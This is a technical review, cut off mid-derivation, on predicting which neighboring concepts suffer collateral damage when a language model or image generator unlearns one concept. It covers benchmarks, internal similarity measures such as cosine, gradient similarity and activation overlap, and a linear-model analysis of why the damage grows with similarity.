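# Predicting which neighboring concepts are damaged when a model unlearns one

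## Unlearning, editing and concept erasure, and how their side effects are scored

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses one piece of knowledge or one ability, without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it to remove personal data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. Knowledge editing, a related method, replaces a single fact, and concept erasure stops an image generator from drawing a particular object or style. All three have side effects because a model uses some of the same internal components for different concepts. A change aimed at horses, for example, can also damage what the model has learned about donkeys. If the similarity between two concepts predicted this damage, developers could choose better targets and protect vulnerable concepts before changing the model.

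In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make Zephyr-7B, an open language model, unlearn knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They tested it with multiple-choice questions that stand in for the dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions; guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but within it the virology and computer security scores dropped steeply, while college biology and college computer science held up. The material lost in virology and computer security was introductory, and Li and colleagues had wanted to keep it.

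In this case, the weapons-related knowledge is the target concept, which someone sets out to remove. Introductory virology is a neighbor because it is close to the target by some stated measure and should have survived. Its loss is collateral damage. A ripple effect is any change outside the target, welcome or unwelcome.

### The three interventions

Unlearning starts from two sets of examples. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should perform as before. The cleanest experiments define both sets exactly. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write twenty questions and answers about each. They trained language models on all of this material, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the models could have learned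 about them only from this training. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) worked with image classifiers. They made a handwritten-digit classifier unlearn every 9 and, in a harder test, made a 100-class photograph classifier unlearn half of the couch pictures.

Removing a whole topic is less exact, because nobody can list every sentence from which Zephyr learned about pathogens. Li and colleagues therefore used a sample of biology papers as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set, and relied on the forgetting to spread from the sample to the rest of the topic.

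Knowledge editing has a much smaller target, a single fact such as who a person's father is. The editor supplies the new answer and tries to leave everything else in the model unchanged.

Concept erasure applies to text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a written prompt. The target may be an object, an artist's style or a person's likeness. Sometimes the forget set is a single word, the concept's name.

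### Representations, gradients and the common methods

A neural network is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Zephyr-7B has about seven billion of them. Given a word or a picture, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, before producing an output. Each list is a representation of the input and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have arrows that point in similar directions.

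Cosine similarity puts a number on this:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two activation vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, a toy network with two activations might represent horse as (3, 4), donkey as (4, 3) and castle as (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so horse and donkey score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and horse and castle score (12 − 12)/25 = 0.

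A gradient is another list, with one entry for every parameter. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and each entry in an example's gradient is how fast the loss on that example would rise if that parameter were increased. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the gradients for two examples point in the same direction, the same parameter changes lower the loss on both, so a step that undoes the learning of one will tend to undo the learning of the other. Gradient similarity is the cosine similarity between two such lists.

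A handful of methods recur in the research on collateral damage:

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards. It changes the parameters so as to raise the loss on the forget set.
- Gradient difference also raises the loss on the forget set, but holds it down on the retain set at the same time. It minimizes −L(forget set) + L(retain set), where L is the average loss.
- Random labeling, a method for classifiers, attaches random answers to the forget-set examples and trains the model on those.
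- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations on forget-set text away from their old values in a chosen direction, and penalizes any movement of the activations on retain-set text. Later papers credit it to Li and colleagues, who produced the Zephyr figures above with a method of this design that they called CUT.
- ELM (erasure of language memory) trains a language model to respond on the target topic as a model ignorant of the subject would.
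- ESD (erased stable diffusion) retrains part of an image generator so that a prompt naming the target gives roughly what a neutral prompt would give.

### Scoring what survives

The easiest way to check for side effects is to run a general benchmark such as MMLU before and after the removal, but an average score can hide severe damage to a few concepts. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on each of 100 concepts, and removing another concept lowers its accuracy to 40% on five neighbors of the target and leaves the other 95 unchanged. The average falls only to 87.5%, even though the model now gets most questions about those five neighbors wrong.

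Dolgova and Stich's experiment with couch pictures shows how summary scores can miss damage to neighboring examples. They tested influence unlearning, which estimates what the deleted examples contributed to the parameters and subtracts it. Over all the retained training pictures, the unlearned model was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than a model retrained without the deleted ones. On the retained couch pictures, it was 25 points less accurate. The method still ranked second of seven on the usual summary scores.

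Damage to neighboring concepts can be measured by scoring a neighbor set separately. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) builds one by pairing each forgotten example with the retained example of the same class that has the highest cosine similarity to it. Maini and colleagues use three test sets, in order of increasing distance from the target: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. They take three measures on each set and combine the nine scores with a harmonic mean, which a single bad score sharply lowers. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

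In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) object that the retain set usually comes from a generic exam with no stated relation to the forget set, so everything between the two goes unmeasured. Their own test sorts questions by distance from the target. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three other recent benchmarks that focus on the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should retain.

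For image erasure, *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a collection of pictures in many artistic styles, separates in-domain from cross-domain retain accuracy. After someone removes the Van Gogh style, the in-domain score is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly when the prompts ask for other styles. The cross-domain score is the same share for prompts about objects. The in-domain score averages over every other style in the collection, including those that look nothing like Van Gogh, so a large loss on the two or three closest styles may barely lower it.

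*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more a removal damages the target's neighbors than unrelated concepts. For each concept, it divides the generator's accuracy after the removal by its accuracy before. Neighbor preservation is the average of these ratios over the target's neighbors, and control preservation is the average over a few unrelated controls. The damage specific to neighbors is control preservation minus neighbor preservation. When the researchers erased horses with SalUn, a variant of random labeling that changes only selected parameters, the generator kept 39% of its accuracy on neighbors such as donkey and pony and 92% on the controls, a difference of 53 points.

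The difference can mislead if it is reported without the two original scores, because it shows whether damage concentrates near the target but not how much damage there was. After unlearning with STEREO, a much more aggressive method, the model scored 15% on the neighbors of horse and 27% on the controls. The difference is only 12 points because STEREO damaged nearly everything. Wang and colleagues also report an "in-domain retain accuracy", but they compute it over neighbors and controls together, so it does not match the *UnlearnCanvas* score of the same name.

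A stronger removal usually does more damage everywhere, which makes two removals hard to compare. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, deal with this by dividing one change by another. They measure perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, and compute

ρ = log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the test texts) / log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the forget set)

If perplexity quadruples on the forget set and doubles on some neighbor, ρ is 0.5. A value near 0 means the neighbor was barely affected, and a value above 1 means it was damaged more than the target. Perplexity is convenient because it doesn't require test questions, but it doesn't measure the share of knowledge lost. In one check by Su and colleagues, perplexity on retained passages from the target's own subject area rose about 3.5-fold, while accuracy on questions about such passages fell only from 57.9% to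 54.3%.

### Damage compared with what?

Every score of this kind compares the modified model with either the original model or a retrained reference, which is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The retrained reference is appealing because it shows what the model would have been like had it never seen that material.

Measured damage depends on whether the unlearned model is compared with the original or with a model retrained without the forgotten concept. Suppose the original classifier recognizes 90% of donkeys, and one retrained without horse pictures recognizes 80%, because the horse pictures had helped the original learn to recognize manes and hooves. An unlearned model that scores 78% has lost 12 points against the original but only 2 against the retrained model. Retraining without horses might instead raise donkey accuracy to 95%, since the classifier has one fewer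 animal to confuse them with. An unlearned model that stays at 90% then shows no damage against the original but 5 points against the retrained model.

The right standard depends on whose interests are at stake. Someone with a legal right to have data deleted can claim something like the retrained model, while a user who needs the model to handle donkeys wants it to do so as well as the original did. A correlation between similarity and damage found under one standard may not hold under the other, because when damage is measured against the original model, similarity may partly predict losses that retraining without the deleted data would also have caused.

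The choice of reference often depends on how long retraining takes. In the couch experiment, retraining took about 1,560 seconds and gradient ascent took under two. Retraining a large language model is usually impractical, so language-model studies tend to compare the unlearned model with the original. Su and colleagues do this, as does *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), which tracks how far the unlearned model's answers drift from the original's wording. Maini and colleagues avoid full retraining by using the invented authors. They train an ordinary pretrained model on the retained authors only, which yields a reference that was never trained on the others.

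Such a reference also shows that correct forgetting does not mean a score of zero. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that the reference scores 0.98 on the authors it was trained on and 0.40 on those it was not. A model can score that high with plausible guesses. Maini and colleagues measured 0.36, in word overlap with the true answers, for a model not yet trained on any of the authors. A method that drives the score to zero has therefore gone too far.

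Both standards are used for image generators. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) aims to keep pictures of the retained concepts close to the original generator's. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares unlearned generators with generators that never saw the target style in training. When prompted for that style, the generators that never saw it consistently produce a recognizable style of their own, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, while the unlearned generators produce inconsistent or styleless pictures. A classifier that checks only whether the target style is absent passes both kinds of generator.

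### Wanted, unavoidable and avoidable changes

Some ripple effects are intended. If an edit changes a model's answer about who someone's father is, its answer about that person's siblings should change too. RippleEdits, a hand-labeled test set, checks for such consequences. Unlearning a topic also relies on effects spreading to related questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and accuracy on these fell along with accuracy on the published ones, as intended.

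Other losses come with any thorough removal. Rinberg and colleagues point to an argument that a model can rebuild a deleted ability from harmless fragments, so a removal that prevents this must also delete some of the fragments. Wang and colleagues argue that image generators have a similar limit, because an edit that reliably displaces one concept must disturb any other whose representation overlaps with it. It is hard to estimate how much of the loss is unavoidable in a given case without a reference model. The benchmark of Li and colleagues has none, so nobody can tell from its scores how much of Zephyr's knowledge of virology would have been lost even in a perfect removal.

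The rest of the damage comes from the method. Li and colleagues also tried an older technique, LLMU, on Zephyr. It left accuracy on the dangerous biology questions at 59.5%, barely below the starting point, yet cut MMLU to 45.2%. Their own method removed far more of the target knowledge and lowered MMLU by only 1.5 points, so much of LLMU's damage was avoidable. Some of the virology loss may be avoidable too, since the retain set was general Wikipedia text with no particular emphasis on virology. Li and colleagues had collected biology texts for the retain set but didn't use them, because unlearning worked better when the retained material was clearly different from the material to be forgotten. They suggest that later methods use these specialized texts to unlearn more precisely.

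### Three forecasts under one name

The claim that similarity predicts collateral damage can mean at least three things, and studies often run them together.

The first forecast compares the damage to different neighbors when the model, the method and the target are fixed. For example, someone about to erase the concept of horses from a model might want to know whether donkeys, zebras or camels will be damaged most.

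The second kind of forecast compares targets, predicting for example whether erasing "dog" does more total damage to neighboring concepts than erasing "castle". It needs one number per target, such as how densely other concepts surround it. Wang and colleagues mainly study this kind.

The third compares models: given the same target and the same method, which model comes off worst?

A forecast can correctly rank the neighbors within each removal and still fail to predict which removals do more damage. Suppose erasing horses lowers the score for donkeys (similarity 0.9) by 20 points and for zebras (0.8) by 10, while erasing castles lowers the score for palaces (0.7) by 50 points and for fortresses (0.6) by 40. Within each removal, the more similar neighbor suffers more. But a single correlation across all four results would suggest that more similar concepts suffer less. Pooling can also make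 a forecast look better than it is. Su and colleagues fit one predictor to many pairs of forget sets and test sets, and found both that some subjects do wider damage when removed and that some are more easily damaged. A good overall fit to such data may come partly from ranking neighbors within a removal and partly from predicting which removals do more damage.

Early evidence on the third forecast is mixed. Rinberg and colleagues found nearly identical damage curves when they compared ELM across four families of language models, which would leave little difference between models to predict. Su and colleagues, using gradient ascent, saw perplexity on the forget set rise about 13-fold in Qwen2.5-7B and about 5-fold in Llama-3.1-8B. These increases measure the effect on the target itself, though, and comparing the models' fragility requires matching the strength of forgetting first.

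## Measuring how similar two concepts are inside a model

Researchers use the model they are about to change to measure how similar two concepts are, through cosine similarity between hidden states, gradient similarity, activation overlap or the measures between whole domains. They also use outside sources, measuring distance in a separate text-embedding model, retrieval rank or path length in a knowledge graph.

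Only a measure of the model's own representations can test whether unlearning one concept damages another because the model represents them similarly. If a model loses the most accuracy on topics whose encyclopedia articles are nearest to the target's, a developer can use that distance to predict damage but still doesn't know whether the model represented those topics similarly. An outside measure also gives the same prediction for every model, so it can't predict which of two models will be damaged more.

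### Cosine similarity between hidden states

The simplest internal measure compares a model's average activations on texts about each concept. A language model computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every word or word fragment at every layer. Researchers choose a layer, average the hidden states over each text and then over all the texts for a concept, and take the cosine similarity between the two concepts' averages. This requires one run of the model per text and no gradients.

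Wang and colleagues do much the same for Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, with 50 prompts per concept. They report cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. Horse is 0.158 from pony and 0.329 from donkey, while castle is more than 0.65 from every animal they tested.

Two items can have a high cosine without being closely related. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) compared questions about facts to be forgotten with questions about facts to be retained, chosen to be as unrelated as possible. The cosines averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Some similarity is expected, because each retained fact has the same subject as a forgotten one.

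A component that all the vectors share can also raise every cosine. In the toy network described earlier, horse was (3, 4) and castle was (4, −3), with a cosine of 0. If the network adds 10 to the first activation for every input, the vectors become (13, 4) and (14, −3), and their cosine rises to 0.87 although the difference between them has not changed. Whitened similarity reduces this effect by rescaling each direction according to how much the model's representations usually vary along it.

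A cosine of 0.6 is hard to interpret without other cosines from the same layer of the same model to compare it with. Small differences may still be informative. When Dahal and colleagues sorted the retained facts by their similarity to the forgotten ones, the least similar quarter had an average cosine of 0.48 and the most similar quarter 0.61. After unlearning, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.85 for the least similar quarter and 0.75 for the most similar. Part of this gap may have existed before unlearning, since these figures are the probabilities afterward and not the drops.

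Averaging works poorly when the forget set is varied. Dolgova and Stich therefore consider how close a retained example lies to the subspace spanned by the forget examples, which contains every vector made by scaling and adding them. Suppose two forget examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a retained example is (0.7, 0.7, 0.14). Its cosine with each forget example is only 0.7, but 98% of its squared length lies in the plane they span. In practice, Dolgova and Stich use the simpler nearest-neighbor search.

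### Measures from outside the model

Rinberg and colleagues measure distance mainly with bge-base, a separate model that turns a text into a single vector. They computed a vector for every English Wikipedia article and use the cosine between two articles' vectors as the similarity of their topics. The index of these vectors takes up about 3 gigabytes and returns the 1,000 nearest articles in under a second on one graphics processor. It inherits Wikipedia's uneven, Western-centric coverage, and its similarity scores reflect which topics appear together in text better than which depend on each other logically or causally.

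Retrieval rank uses the same index but keeps only the order of the articles, with the closest to the target at rank 1. A given rank tends to mean a closer relation when Wikipedia has more articles on the subject. The 400th article from *Influenza* may still be closely related, while the 50th from *Hadza people of Tanzania* may already be off topic. Rank also exaggerates small differences near the target, where many articles have almost the same cosine.

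Both measures give misleading results for words with several meanings. The nearest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of that name, and the second nearest is about Citrus Red 2, a food dye. *Rainbow Herbicides*, the article a chemist would want, is third, and *Blood orange* is sixth.

Rinberg and colleagues had crowd workers check the ranking by choosing which of two topics was closer to a third. The workers agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one topic was in the top ten and the other was far down the list. When both were far down, agreement fell to chance. The ranking is therefore better for sorting topics into broad bands than for distinguishing rank 300 from rank 600.

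Measuring path length requires a knowledge graph, a database such as Wikidata that stores facts as links between things (Einstein, *won*, Nobel Prize). The distance between two things is the number of links on the shortest route between them. In GONE, the answer to a retained fact must be more than three links from the answer to the forgotten fact. For example, a model made to forget Einstein's Nobel Prize may be tested on his link to Germany. The Nobel Prize and Germany are only two links apart through Einstein, so the rule makes sense only if the search ignores that route.

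Path length takes only a few whole-number values and weights every link equally. It can also be a poor match for similarity inside the model. Among the GONE pairs, all chosen for their distance in the graph, 1.6% had hidden-state cosines above 0.8.

### Gradient similarity

Hidden states show how a model processes two inputs, and gradients show which parameters would change its answers to them. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, define gradient similarity for two facts x and y, each written as a question q and an answer a:

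GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here P is the probability that the model gives the answer, and ∇P is its gradient. Replacing P with the loss −log P gives the same result, because it only reverses and rescales both gradients.

Comparing gradients takes the most compute and memory of these measures. Each fact needs a backward pass through the network, and for a model with seven billion parameters, the gradient takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, whereas a hidden state has only a few thousand entries.

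Qin and colleagues tested gradient similarity on knowledge edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. It correlated at up to 0.85 with how well an edit spread to facts that should logically change with it. For facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's probability. They take this as confirmation that the measure is specific to wanted ripple effects, but it is a negative result for predicting collateral damage.

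Gradient similarity also differs from similarity of meaning. "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" have very similar gradients, while the same fact in English and Chinese has a gradient similarity close to zero in Baichuan, a bilingual model. In both cases, gradient similarity matched how edits spread. After an edit changed DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the models also completed the negated sentence with "Syria". Edits made in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other.

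Little is known about how much the score depends on wording. Qin and colleagues phrased one fact in three ways and found that the gradient's size was distributed across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in nearly the same way each time. But cosine similarity depends on direction, and two gradients with the same size in every layer can still be perpendicular.

### Activation overlap

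A cosine between two averages treats each concept as a single point. Activation overlap, written κ, takes account of how far each concept spreads. Wang and colleagues define a concept's region as the activations of all the prompts that make the generator draw it, widened by a radius ρ. Then

κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts also occupy / volume of the target's region

A κ of 0 means the target shares no space with other concepts, and a κ of 1 means it shares all of its space with them. κ also appears in the paper's theorem on the trade-off between erasing a concept thoroughly and preserving its neighbors.

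Nobody can compute these volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples:

1. They write 50 prompts for each concept from the same templates, changing only the concept word. At step 25 of the 50 steps that turn noise into a picture, they record the output of a middle layer through which the prompt guides the image, and average it over the positions in the image. This gives 50 vectors per concept.
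2. They start with ten plausible neighbors and three unrelated controls. They keep a candidate if the distance between its average vector and the target's falls in the lowest quarter of all the distances between concepts in this pool.
3. They set the radius to the median cosine distance between the target's own samples, which is 0.15 for horse and 0.18 for castle.
4. They count the target samples that have at least one neighbor's sample within that radius, and divide by the number of target samples.

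For example, suppose there are five horse samples, whose distances to their nearest mare samples are 0.04, 0.09, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.30. With a radius of 0.15, mare covers three of the five, so the estimate is 0.6. If a pony sample lies 0.10 from the fourth horse sample, adding pony raises the estimate to 0.8. Adding another neighbor that is close only to the first four horse samples leaves the estimate at 0.8.

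The real figures for horse follow this pattern. Mare alone covers 0.78 of horse's samples. Pony alone covers 0.72, but these are mostly the same samples as mare's, so adding it raises the estimate only to 0.81. Stallion, donkey, foal, zebra and mule then add nothing. Castle has six neighbors to horse's seven, but each covers only 0.05 to 0.12 of castle's samples, and together they cover 0.27. The estimate requires no gradients, but with 14 concepts in the pool it requires generating 700 images per target.

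A high κ depends partly on which words are on the candidate list. Mares, stallions and foals are horses, and all five neighbors found for dog (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are dogs. Castle's neighbors include palaces and cathedrals, which are different buildings. Someone erasing horses from a generator presumably wants mares gone too, so much of horse's κ of 0.81 may not reflect a risk to concepts worth keeping. Donkey alone covers 0.41 of the horse samples, zebra 0.30 and mule 0.22. These separate figures could help rank one target's neighbors, which κ can't do.

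The estimates are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. If the 50 prompts are treated as independent draws, an estimate of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.055, which is too large to distinguish horse (0.81) from bear (0.82) or cat (0.77). One of the published checks is also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report that castle's κ stays at 0.27 when a stricter cutoff leaves it with a single neighbor, but none of its six neighbors covers more than 0.12 alone.

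### Why κ depends on which concept is the target

Cosine similarity is symmetric because a · b equals b · a, so donkey gets the same score when horse is erased as horse gets when donkey is erased. κ can differ between the two directions because it divides by the target's samples and uses the target's spread as the radius.

Suppose activations lie along a line. A broad concept has samples at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, with a median internal distance of 20. A narrow concept has samples at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, with a median internal distance of 2. When the broad concept is the target, three of its five samples (0, 10 and 20) lie within 20 of a narrow sample, so κ is 0.6. When the narrow concept is the target, none of its samples lies within 2 of a broad one, so κ is 0.

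Retrieval rank is asymmetric too, since article A can be the closest neighbor of article B even when many other articles are closer to A than B is. Rinberg and colleagues allow for this by not requiring their distance to be symmetric. An asymmetric measure is not necessarily worse, because damage and people's judgments of similarity may also be asymmetric.

### How much κ changes with the layer and the step

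A network has many layers, and an image generator runs through them again at every step. Each combination gives a different set of activations and so a different κ. Wang and colleagues repeated their estimate at several of them:

| Where and when | Castle | Cat | Horse | Bear | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, step 10 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Middle layer, step 25 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
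| Middle layer, step 40 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| A later layer, step 25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| A still later layer, step 25 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Castle's κ is 0.77 at step 10, almost as high as the animals' values. This is probably because the image is still mostly noise and few of the features that distinguish a castle from a palace have formed. At one of the later layers, castle scores higher than cat.

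Wang and colleagues rely on the order of the concepts instead of the values, which are less steady. The order at every other layer they tried has a rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the order at the middle layer, and the orders at steps 10 and 40 correlate at 0.93 and 0.96 with the order at step 25. However, these correlations use only five to seven concepts, and the only large gap among the original five is between castle and the animals.

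The κ values don't carry over to other generators. In SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, castle's κ is 0.72, higher than cat's 0.65. FLUX has a different architecture with no equivalent layer, and a substitute estimate is near 1 even for unrelated pairs, so it can't distinguish neighbors from controls. Overlap also varies with the text encoder, the part of the system that reads the prompt. One of SDXL's text encoders places nine of ten concepts in overlapping regions, while one of FLUX's shows no measurable overlap for any of the five concepts tested.

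### Similarity between whole domains

When the target is a large body of knowledge such as biology, researchers compare two clouds of vectors, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, divide the spread within the clouds by the separation between them. Their measure is now known as the Variance Entanglement Score:

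VES = (V_R + V_F) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)

V_R and V_F are the average squared distances of the retain and forget vectors from their own means, μ_R and μ_F, and μ is the mean of all the vectors. A higher score means more entanglement. If the retain vectors are at 0 and 2 on a line and the forget vectors are at 4 and 6, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the forget vectors move to 1 and 3, so that the sets interleave, the score rises to 2/0.25 = 8.

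The score has no upper limit, and its scale differs between datasets. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement from two collections of small photographs. The scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 964, 2,831 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100, which has 100. A "low" score on CIFAR-100 is close to a "medium" score on CIFAR-10. The score also measures separation using only the means of the two sets. If the retain vectors form a ring around the forget vectors, the means coincide and the score becomes infinite, even though the sets don't touch.

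Two other measures compare the full shape of the clouds. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k within the retain set + average k within the forget set − 2 × average k between the sets

The result is near 0 when vectors are as close to the other set as to their own, and it grows as the sets separate. It also depends on how quickly the kernel falls with distance, so researchers often sum several kernels that fall at different rates. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto a random line, sorts the projected points of each set, pairs them in order and averages the squared gaps. It repeats this for many lines. For the two arrangements above, which already lie on a line, it gives 16 and 1. For both measures, unlike the Variance Entanglement Score, a higher value means less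 entanglement.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, computed all three measures for six small language models that they had trained to separate biology from other knowledge to different degrees. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each text and scaled each average to length 1. They report only how each measure changes relative to an ordinarily trained model, because the absolute values are not comparable between pairs of domains. The more of this separating training they used, the further biology moved from the retained domain by all three measures.

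The measures don't always agree so well. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares image classifiers from ordinary training with classifiers from a method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low under small changes. It reports no clear difference between them on the variance-based score, while a Wasserstein-based score shows less entanglement under the second method, both before and after unlearning. All these measures need only forward passes, but each gives a single number for a pair of domains, so they can help compare targets or models but can't identify which concepts within the retained domain are most at risk.

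## Why forgetting one example changes predictions on similar ones

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes collateral damage to features that the forgotten and retained examples share. For a single small update, a short calculation gives the size of the damage, which depends on a measure of similarity between the two examples.

### One step of gradient ascent

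Suppose a model with parameters θ has a loss L_f on an example f that it should forget, and a loss L_q on another example q that it should keep. Gradient ascent adds a multiple of the forgotten example's gradient to the parameters:

θ′ = θ + η ∇L_f

The step size η is a small positive number. Multiplying each entry of ∇L_q by the change in its parameter and adding up the results gives the approximate change in the loss on q:

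L_q(θ′) − L_q(θ) ≈ η ∇L_q · ∇L_f

In a model with two parameters, suppose the forgotten example has gradient (3, 4) and the step size is 0.01. The unlearning step moves the parameters by (0.03, 0.04) and raises the loss on the forgotten example by 0.25. The same step raises the loss by 0.24 on a neighbor with gradient (4, 3), leaves it unchanged on an example with the perpendicular gradient (4, −3), and lowers it by 0.24 on one with gradient (−4, −3).

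The lengths of the gradients matter as well as their directions. A neighbor with gradient (0.4, 0.3) has the same gradient similarity to the forgotten example as the neighbor with (4, 3), a cosine of 0.96, but its loss rises by only 0.024. Dividing the change on the neighbor by the change on the forgotten example gives

(∇L_q · ∇L_f) / ‖∇L_f‖² = gradient similarity × ‖∇L_q‖ / ‖∇L_f‖

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) uses this ratio, with gradients of the output instead of the loss, to define how similar two inputs are to a network. Like κ, it is asymmetric. The paper tries to explain why a network trained on badly aligned maps and satellite images could align them with a median error of 3.5 pixels, compared with 18 in its training data. Its explanation is that each training step on one example also changes the output for similar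 examples, so random errors in the labels average out. When a step is meant to make the model forget an example, the same effect damages its predictions on similar ones.

### From gradients to representations

In a linear model, the gradient calculation reduces to a comparison of representations. Linear regression predicts a number θ · x, where x is the vector that represents the input. If the correct answer is y, the error is r = θ · x − y. With a loss of ½r², the gradient is r times x, so

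∇L_q · ∇L_f = r_q r_f ⟨x_q, x_f⟩

where ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ is the inner product of the two representations. The same formula holds for a deep network with one numerical output if unlearning changes only the final linear layer. In that case, x is the list of activations that enter this layer.

When every layer changes, the relation is looser. For networks that use each parameter only once, Charpiat and colleagues show that the inner product of the two output gradients equals

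Σ λᵢ aᵢ(x_q) aᵢ(x_f)

Here aᵢ is an activation, and the sum runs over all layers. The weight λᵢ depends on how strongly the neurons that receive this activation affect the output for each of the two inputs. Suppose one layer's activations are (1, 2) for one input and (2, 1) for the other. Their cosine is 0.8, but if the weights are 1 and −1, the layer contributes 2 − 2 = 0. A cosine from one layer omits these weights and the other layers, so it can only approximate the similarity that governs the update.

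### Why the damage grows with the square of the similarity

The first-order rule has an awkward consequence for a well-trained model. If the model already predicts q almost perfectly, r_q is close to zero, and so is the predicted damage. For linear regression, the exact change after one step has a second term:

change in L_q = η r_q r_f ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ + ½ η² r_f² ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

The first term can raise or lower the loss, depending on the signs of the two errors. The second term is never negative and doesn't depend on how well the model predicts q. Across many examples, the first terms tend to cancel while the second terms add up.

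Dolgova and Stich prove a version of this for any number of steps, with a retrained reference as the standard. In their setting, the correct answers are a linear function of the representation plus random noise with variance σ². The model unlearns one example by gradient ascent. On average over the noise, its squared error on a retained example exceeds that of the retrained model by approximately

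c σ² ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

The factor c depends on the forgotten example, the step size and the number of steps, but not on q. The remaining terms shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The effect of retraining shrinks faster, as 1/n², because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the fit. Measuring damage against the original model instead of the retrained one would therefore give almost the same answer here, though not in general.

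For vectors of length 1, the inner product is the cosine. Relative to an example identical to the forgotten one, the damage is:

| Cosine with the forgotten example | Relative damage |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 |

A neighbor with similarity 0.9 loses more than three times as much as one with similarity 0.5. The size of both losses also depends on c. If each step multiplies the error on the forgotten example by g, then c = (gᵀ − 1)² after T steps. With g = 1.1, c is about 2.5 after ten steps and 33 after twenty, so the extra ten steps raise the damage to both neighbors about thirteenfold and leave the ratio between them unchanged. The formula can therefore rank neighbors within one removal, but predicting how much they will lose also requires knowing how much the method increases the error on the forgotten example.

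Squaring also removes the sign, so unlearning damages predictions on an example with a cosine of −0.9 as much as on one with a cosine of 0.9. A forecast that ranked examples by plain cosine would list the −0.9 example as the least damaged.

### Random labels and later fine-tuning

Dolgova and Stich also analyze random labeling, using logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no questions. The model computes the logit θ · x and converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 4 gives 98%. They assume the model has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

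Each random-label update adds multiples of the forgotten examples' vectors to θ. The parameters therefore move only within the span of those vectors, and the logit of a retained example changes only through the part of its vector that lies in that span. This part is its projection, which can be written as a weighted sum Σ αᵢxᵢ of the forgotten examples. Leaving aside weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters a little at each step, the result is

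change in the logit of q = Σ αᵢ × (change in the logit of forgotten example i)

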